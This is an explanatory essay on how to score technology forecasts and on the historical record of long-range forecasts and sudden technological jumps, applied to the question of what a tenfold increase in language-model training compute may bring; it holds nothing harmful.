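# Expert forecasts of technological breakthroughs, and what ten times more scale will do for language models

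## Calibration, sudden advances and what is meant by ten times more scale

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write text and code by predicting which fragment comes next in a very large body of existing text. Much of the improvement in these models has come from making them bigger and training them on more text, and developers plan to go further. Engineers, economists and research panels have put dates and probabilities on new technologies since at least the 1960s, and some of those forecasts failed badly. Given that record, what we should expect from the next tenfold increase in the scale of language models depends on how we score forecasts, what grows tenfold, and what counts as a sharp gain.

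### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated when about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. If a panel gives each of 100 events a 90% chance and 60 of them happen, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Calibration is different from accuracy in the everyday sense, which is how often the outcome judged more likely occurs. The panel's accuracy is 60%, and it would have been the same if the panel had given each event a 60% chance, but its calibration would have been perfect.

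Good calibration does not prove knowledge, however. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones; another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, and only one is of any use. A forecaster can even guarantee calibration by a mechanical procedure, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

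B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the rain example, the two forecasters score 0 and 0.25. The table shows the calculation for two invented sets of four forecasts.

| Event | Outcome | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
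|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Brier score | | | 0.1575 | | 0.2275 |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% for three of the four events. The bold one did better on each of those three but has the worse score overall, because a single confident miss lost more than the three hits gained. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating anything other than their honest probability, so overstating and understating confidence are both losing strategies.

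The score also splits into two parts, which Foster and Hart call calibration and refinement. The panel that said 90% a hundred times has a Brier score of 0.33. Calibration accounts for 0.09 of this, which is the square of the 0.3 gap between the forecast of 0.9 and the true rate of 0.6. Refinement accounts for the other 0.24, because the panel gave the same forecast to events that happened and events that did not. Anyone can remove the calibration error afterwards by reading "90%" as "60%", but removing the refinement error takes enough knowledge of the subject to tell those events apart.

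Forecasters often give a range instead of a probability, such as "between 2030 and 2040, with 90% confidence". If such ranges contain the true answer only half the time, they are too narrow. Collins, in *The three faces of overconfidence*, follows the psychologists Moore and Healy in calling this overprecision, and distinguishes it from overrating one's performance or one's rank among others. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on an analysis of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which forecasters had 53% confidence in their accuracy but were correct 23% of the time. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors on average up to about a year ahead, but not beyond. They published the work on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, and it covered surveys from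 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). People who forecast a new technology ten years out seldom have the regular feedback on familiar quantities that these professionals had, so there is little reason to expect smaller errors from them.

### Why breakthroughs are hard to score

A weather forecaster gets 365 results a year, but breakthroughs are rare, and this distorts the score. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible breakthroughs arrive by their date. Someone who knows only this base rate and says 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475. That is much better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%, but it shows no skill at telling which breakthroughs will arrive. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* therefore uses the score from always forecasting the average frequency as the benchmark a useful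 forecast has to beat. For new technologies, hardly anyone knows that frequency in advance.

A single surprise is also weak evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. If a forecaster gives each of several events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen, and among ten independent events the chance of at least one is 65%. Twenty resolved questions are still a small sample. If four of the twenty events happen, the true rate may seem closer to 20%, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four or more in about 13% of such sets. Questions about AI are also seldom independent. One new training method can raise results on a dozen benchmarks in the same year, and those dozen surprises then provide little more information than one.

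Few forecasting questions about advanced AI have been resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Many of the remaining forecasts are too vague to assess. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for lessons in old long-range forecasts and found few it could use. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether a program that only does well on intelligence tests, or one that beats people at chess, would qualify. Most of the old forecasts are also hard to score because they came without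 a stated confidence, and getting half of one's predictions right is a poor result at 90% confidence but an excellent one at 50%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided some of these problems in his studies of political experts by fixing the possible answers beforehand, so he knew how well random guessing would do.

Unclear definitions also complicate AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. A forecaster can be right about when a capability will arrive but decades off about when it will be deployed or transform society. They add that clearer terms would not end the dispute, because people with similar training still draw very different conclusions from the same data.

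### What grows tenfold

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's growth as growth in parameters, data and compute together. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

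"Ten times more scale" here means ten times the training compute. A developer can use that compute to train the same model on ten times as much text, or a model with ten times the parameters on the same text. Usually the model grows by less than ten times. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, for example, each rises by a factor of about 3.2.

A tenfold increase in scale is also a smaller step than the early history of these models might suggest. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take roughly a hundred times more compute than the last, so a tenfold increase is half a generation on a logarithmic scale. But the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Version numbers are therefore a poor guide to scale, and comparing two products mixes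 the effect of compute with the effects of other changes, such as better data or a more efficient training method.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text and code, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates latent capabilities and the later techniques draw them out.

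Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by the loss, or log-perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts the next token on average. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token in a text kept out of training. A loss of 0.80 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of 45% in the geometric mean, and a loss of 0.70 corresponds to 50%. As compute grows, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve called the scaling law.

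A difference of five percentage points in guessing tokens is a poor guide to what a model can do, and Pachocki concedes that the loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. The lowest possible loss is above zero, because no one can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects small reductions near that minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, which is a conjecture and would be hard to test while the minimum is unknown. The loss also does not measure what post-training adds. Teaching a model to reason step by step before it answers drastically improves its abilities without lowering its loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a measure of pretraining alone leaves out at least half the picture, and that differences in tokens and test data make figures from different developers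 hard to compare.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the share of correct answers. Benchmarks measure practical ability more directly than the loss does, but each covers a narrow band of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so scores at either end are little help in telling which model is better.

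The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Every model gets a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all known results at once. Models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so any trend that appears against either one was not assumed in the fit.

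Epoch AI's index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI says that when the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, a measure by the research group METR of how long a task a model can complete with a stated reliability, based on the time a skilled human would need. Small differences call for caution because the scores' ranges of uncertainty can overlap. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 (range 151.3 to 155.1) and the next record-setter, GPT-5.2 Pro, scores 155.1 (range 153.0 to 157.2).

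A single number also cannot cleanly capture a model's different abilities, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, Claude models scored higher than the fitted curve predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the same criticism of any single index, and notes that the ECI supports comparisons between models but not claims about what a model can do in absolute terms. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the result. The index tracks the pace of general progress reasonably well, but it is a weak measure of any particular skill.

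### Three senses of a sharp gain

People who disagree about whether the next tenfold increase will bring a "sharp" gain often have different graphs in mind.

A gain can be sharp in compute, meaning that ability, plotted against training compute, jumps or bends upward in a way that could not be predicted from the trend in smaller models. How sharp the gain looks depends heavily on how ability is measured. Epoch AI gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks, one of which has scores that rise more steeply with ability. The same gain, from 140 to 150 on the ECI, raises a model's expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Researchers also disagree about how closely benchmark scores follow compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large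 Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law described accuracy on several popular tests well, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues consider such regularities well established for multiple-choice tests but much less explored for open-ended work such as solving mathematical problems or writing software.

A gain can be sharp in calendar time, meaning that progress per month or year far exceeds the earlier rate. The extreme case is a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous pace. Timing matters here as much as technology. If a developer waits three years and then uses ten times as much compute at once, performance jumps in calendar time even if it improves smoothly with compute.

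Finally, a gain can be sharp in its consequences, when people can suddenly do something with the model that was not worth attempting before. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the coding models of late 2025 were only incrementally better but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder problems became feasible. This is one user's impression, but it is plausible because work is often not worth delegating below a certain threshold of reliability.

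An advance can be sharp in one sense and modest in another, as a hypothetical case shows. A firm wants a model to process insurance claims, each of which takes 100 steps, and one wrong step spoils the claim. The firm will use the model once it completes more than half of the claims correctly. At this developer, each tenfold increase in compute has taken a year and halved the error rate per step. The next increase also takes a year and cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. The gain is modest relative to both compute and calendar time, because both trends continue unchanged. But its consequences are sharp, because the share of claims completed without error rises from 37% to 61% and the firm starts using the model. If the developer had finished the same training run only one month after the last, the gain would also have been sharp in calendar time, but it would still have followed the trend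 for compute. If each claim took 1,000 steps, the model would complete fewer than 1% of them both before and after the advance, so the firm still wouldn't use it.

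## Long-range technology forecasts scored decades later

People remember some forecasts, such as the confident dismissals of powered flight, because they failed, so we cannot use anecdotes to estimate how often forecasters are wrong. That requires checking every forecast in a collection of old ones by the same rule, which researchers have done for only a handful of collections that look more than ten years ahead.

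### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known collection of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each innovation independently on a five-point scale. Predictions that had come true were rated 1 if they were remarkable and 2 if they were good. A 3 meant the innovation had not happened yet but might, and a 4 or 5 meant the prediction was a mistake. About 45% of the innovations passed, with an average rating of 2 or lower.

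Cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes got some of the best ratings. Human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence got the worst. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. The pass mark was strict. An innovation failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and one gave it a 3, an average of 2.125.

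A success rate of 45% shows overconfidence only if Kahn and Wiener expected a higher one, and their expectations are unclear. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation a great likelihood of arriving before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers two readings. On the stricter reading, they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. On the milder one, they thought 90 to 95 of them had a "great likelihood" of arriving, which might mean a probability of 65% to 90% for each.

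Muehlhauser prefers the stricter reading because of a second list in the book. It contains 25 less likely possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so he infers that they put everything on the main list above 83%. This assumes that the probabilities for the two lists do not overlap. If Kahn and Wiener meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole, they could have given some innovations on the main list a 75% chance. They also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this to cover their broad scenarios and not the list, although he finds it somewhat hard to imagine that they expected nearly all of such radical ideas to come true.

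On Albright's count, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts score poorly under both readings. If they gave every innovation a 92.5% chance, their Brier score is 0.47. If they gave every innovation 65%, the bottom of the milder range, it is 0.29, still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. A more lenient threshold for counting forecasts as correct could bring the score below 0.25 under the milder reading, but not under the stricter one.

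Forecasts outside this book also varied widely in accuracy between fields. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes how George Wise, in 1976, sorted old forecasts that he could judge right or wrong into 18 technological areas. The share that came true ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the most successful area.

### Partial success in Japan's surveys

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology every five years since 1969, according to Cuhls (2016). The surveys look up to 30 years ahead and have relied on the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question, see how the group answered, and answer again.

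During the ninth survey, in 2009 and 2010, the organisers also checked whether the topics in the first five surveys had come true. About 70% had at least partly come true, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). In checks made roughly 20 years after each survey, 28% of the topics in the first survey had fully come true, and the share fell with each later survey, to 10% for the fifth. Including topics that had partly come true raises the share to 64% for the first survey and 68% for the fifth, so the decline disappears.

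None of these percentages measures how accurately the experts predicted when each technology would arrive. If they expected a technology after 25 years, its absence after 20 is not an error. If they expected it after five years and it took 18, they were wrong by 13 years, but it still counts as a success at the 20-year check.

Asking the experts again does not necessarily make their dates more accurate either. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that repeating the round moved the median date in about a fifth of the topics, usually to two or three years later. In about half of them, the spread of answers narrowed to around five years. The experts agreed more closely, but they could have converged on a wrong date as easily as on a right one.

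Specialist knowledge may bias experts towards optimism. Tichy studied Delphi surveys from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998 and found that the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who claimed somewhat less knowledge. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasts, summarises his result.

### Why success rates range from 10% to 76%

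Military forecasters appear to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. One forecast was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior civilian scientists of the US Army scored the statements between 0 and 1, giving partial credit when a technology did some of what the forecaster had described. A technology counted as available if, in any technologically developed country, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally.

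The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Statements about weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50, partly because the forecasters contradicted each other. One expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform.

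These scores don't measure calibration, because Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats. They turned "X is possible by 2020 if research goes well" into "X will be available by 2020". They also dropped statements too vague to judge and acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast. But they scored the forecasts in 2018, so more could still have come true by 2020. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they cite an accuracy of "76% or better" as a reason for NATO to use such forecasts in managing its research.

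Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported a much lower figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the year it named, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead did. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. The others included the technology's field, maturity and complexity, and the region where the forecast originated (New Space Economy, 2026).

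A longer horizon cannot explain why this result is so much worse than the military one. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the military forecasts looked further ahead. But the two studies used very different tests for success. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* used a different test again. It covers 40 breakthroughs selected by the magazine MIT Technology Review, only four of which had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years.

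| Forecasts | Scoring | Years ahead | Test for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations from *The Year 2000* | Albright | 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Japan's first five surveys | Institute for Future Engineering | Up to 30 | Full or partial realisation by about 2010 | About 70% |
| 81 military statements | Kott and Perconti | 20 to 29 | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 |
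| Dated technology events | Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Arrival within 30% of the forecast horizon | 14% |
| 40 breakthroughs from a magazine | *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* | 10 to 15 | More than $10 billion in sales | 10% |

Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that a portable radar would be available in 2020, and a company began selling one in 2010 but few armies bought it. The forecast would get full marks under Kott and Perconti's rule, because the radar was on sale before 2020. Fye and colleagues' rule allows an error of 30% of the forecast's length, which is six years here. The forecast would fail under that rule because the radar arrived before 2014. It would also fail the sales test, because so few were sold. The forecaster's knowledge of radar is the same under all three rules, so the percentages in the table do not rank the forecasters.

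### What old forecasts can still show

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why he thinks the old collections of forecasts teach us little, including vague wording and missing probabilities. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, but the two sources for checking it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

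A more serious problem is the lack of a baseline. Forecasters can raise or lower their success rate by choosing easier or harder questions, so 76% means little unless we know how an informed outsider or a simple trend line would have scored on the same questions. Hardly any of the old exercises recorded this. A small study of mental health care, described by Kott and Perconti, comes closer than most. In 1981 its forecasters said that nine developments would occur by 2011 and nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but chance is an easy baseline to beat.

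Muehlhauser also points out that few of these forecasters had a strong reason to be accurate, since their sponsors rarely planned to check the results. Nobody assigned forecasting methods at random, so we cannot tell which method works best. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy differed by method, but this could be because people use some methods for easier questions. Muehlhauser also doubts how far the results apply to people with different training who forecast different things.

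To get a better answer, Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up from the team behind the 2013 study, with at least 400 long-range forecasts. Its scoring rule could count a correct forecast as wrong. For example, a 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the follow-up recorded a 13-year error because the stations already had them in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the data.

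His objections undermine the overall success rates much more than they do comparisons within a single study. In both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's, forecasts about information technologies scored better than forecasts about physical ones, even though the same judges within each study scored both kinds by the same rule. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Questions about computers may have been easier. But Albright's explanation is plausible. He argued that steady improvements and falling costs were already visible in 1967, which would also apply to other technologies with long trends.

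Tetlock's study of political experts avoids most of these problems. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on forecasts of one to two years and about 16 on longer ones (the square roots of the calibration scores that Muehlhauser reports). But most of the longer forecasts covered only three to five years, so they tell us little about calibration over decades.

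### Expert ranges and trend models for energy costs

Forecasts of cost are easier to score, because a cost is a number and experts can give a range for it. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that these ranges are often too narrow. In retrospective reviews, a technology's actual cost or performance fell outside them too frequently. To improve the ranges, they suggest that technical experts work in several rounds with people who understand public policy and how technologies spread.

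Energy costs also offer a baseline, because researchers can compare the experts with simple trend models. A common one is Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is the cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 28%, for example, a tenfold increase in production cuts it by about 66%. The formula is a power law, like the ones researchers fit to language models, but with production in place of training compute. In a rival model, the general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by fitting them to the early data and predicting the later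 costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon then compared both kinds of model with experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They took six energy technologies for which experts had given cost ranges, made model forecasts using only data from before the forecast date, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

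The experts' ranges were too narrow, and their central estimates were too high. But this was a small test, covering at most ten years and technologies whose costs tend to move together. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in most cases, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the research centre CMCC. New technologies often have no data to fit a model to, and experts may then be the only source. Gambhir (2021) adds that a technology's learning rate may change as it matures, and that a shortage of materials or a physical limit could end a past trend.

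It may help to ask experts about something they know better than future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much they had to be customised. They then looked up how fast the costs of similar technologies had fallen. For solar and onshore wind technologies, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Sievert and colleagues made this check after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

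### Which technologies came late and which came early

Most of the failed forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were for technologies that came late or never came, such as hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener also suspected that power companies would build fast-breeder nuclear reactors widely in the 1980s and 1990s, but they did not. Physical military technologies missed their predicted dates more often than information technologies did.

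These collections make experts look more optimistic about technology than they were. A forecast that a technology will exist by 2000 counts as correct if the technology arrives in 1975, even if the forecaster expected it in 1999, so only lateness counts as an error. The collections also omit inventions that nobody put on a list, which are the clearest cases of experts expecting too little.

Forecasts of energy costs have mostly been too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies that Meng and colleagues studied, actual costs in 2019 were below the median forecasts. Both the experts and the trend models underestimated progress. Quartz reports that Gambhir found offshore wind costs fell much faster than in any of the 2014 forecasts he compared. Solar deployment has also exceeded expectations. According to pv magazine, first-quarter forecasts by the research firm BloombergNEF have averaged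 about 10% below actual deployment since 2011.

The error was especially large for batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* draws on a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which pointed to a battery pack price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024, 26 years early. Battery prices had been falling for a long time, and the experts expected the fall to slow much more than it did. Forecasts of human hibernation had no comparable record to extrapolate and relied on the hope of a scientific advance.

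Among the dated forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored, events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later, so this contrast does not imply a simple correction, such as adding ten years to every date.

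## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

The experts who misjudged battery prices had a steady trend to extrapolate. Forecasting is harder when a technology departs from its trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies history for clues about the future of AI, has tried to count how often this happens.

### How AI Impacts counted the jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The group first collected around ninety suggestions of inventions that might have brought sudden progress by asking on social media, searching for abrupt-looking graphs and, according to the magazine Discover, offering $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. For each case it then looked for a quantity with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton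 a worker could clean in a day, and left out contrived measures that were bound to contain a jump.

At each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the quantity had been improving until then. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they treated earlier progress as linear or exponential, depending on which seemed to fit, and took the average rate between two earlier records. After a single jump they kept the old rate, and they switched to a faster one only after two jumps in a row. The size of a jump is

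jump in years = (new record − previous record) / earlier rate − years since the previous record

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the records. Korzekwa (2020) gives the example of suspension bridges in *Description vs simulated prediction*. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York added more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at that rate. The formula subtracts the elapsed years, so a record that stays flat for a century and then returns to the trend all at once doesn't count as a jump.

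AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least 100 years. Many appeared in sparse or noisy data, where no one could have been confident about the trend. One researcher therefore judged which jumps clearly broke an established trend, and called these robust. Fourteen robust jumps were larger than 100 years. They occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and came from ten events.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
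|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
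| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | About 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

Nuclear weapons, the largest robust jump since the pyramids, show how to calculate the size of a jump when the earlier trend is exponential. Relative effectiveness measures an explosive's power as the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. It was about 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800 and 1.85 for the best explosive of 1942, so explosive power doubled about every 605 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500, roughly 2,400 times the previous record, or 11.25 doublings. Multiplying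 11.25 by 605 and subtracting the three years since 1942 gives a jump of about 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

The price of an explosion shows no such jump. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises this to $111,000. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price dates from 1920 and leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no clear sign that nuclear explosions were cheaper at first. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost per death. By that measure, the wartime bombs, including their development, cost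 about as much as firebombing, and by 1950 nuclear weapons cost about a tenth as much.

Penicillin quickly became the preferred treatment for syphilis, but its effect on deaths from the disease was smooth. Doctors first gave penicillin to a patient in 1941, and American factories were mass-producing it by 1944. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. Deaths did fall steeply, but the fastest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well in patients who took it, although it was much more unpleasant.

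Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was based on two years of competition results. Two cases are too few to tell whether AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

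### What the count says about the base rate

Of the 38 trends, 12 had a large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure, about a third, as a loose upper bound on the share of technologies with such jumps, because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain them. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years and called them rare. The later investigation found 15 events with robust jumps of that size, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought.

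Even within the 38 trends, the base rate depends on the question. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which implies about a 1% chance of one in a decade. That figure is relevant to forecasts for the next ten years. For predicting how the next large improvement will arrive, the relevant figure is the share of a trend's total progress that came from such jumps, which averaged 14% because each jump is so large. Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary trend.

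The choice of measure matters at least as much. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was much faster than a ship, which took over a week, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Across the study, the 16 measures of product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this is because people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and find many small ones. This explanation fits the price of explosives, but only three of the measures came close to measuring the overall value of an activity, so the evidence is thin.

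A jump can also look much smaller when measured against a different curve. The Great Eastern, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially. If ships in general followed the same curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones. Explosive power doubled every 605 years before 1945, so a 12% improvement would have counted as 100 years of progress. A quantity that doubles every year has to rise a thousandfold at once to gain ten years. This makes the measure a poor guide to language models, whose measured abilities have grown much faster than most things in the study. A gain could be abrupt enough to upset people's plans and still count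 as less than ten years of progress. The study measures progress only over time, so it gives no direct evidence of how much a tenfold increase in compute will improve language models.

Jumps may still be a useful warning of changes in the growth rate. Grace noticed a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. Explosives are a clear example, with the record rising from 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times by 1960 (Grace, 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

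### Which jumps experts could have foreseen

Experts may be able to foresee a break in a trend if they know about work that the trend line does not reflect. The intercontinental missile of 1957 is a good example. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in the study's payload trend flew at under 300 knots. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and Grace argues that anyone following both trends could have predicted a leap in speed once rockets had the range. She argues this with hindsight and does not show that anyone did predict it.

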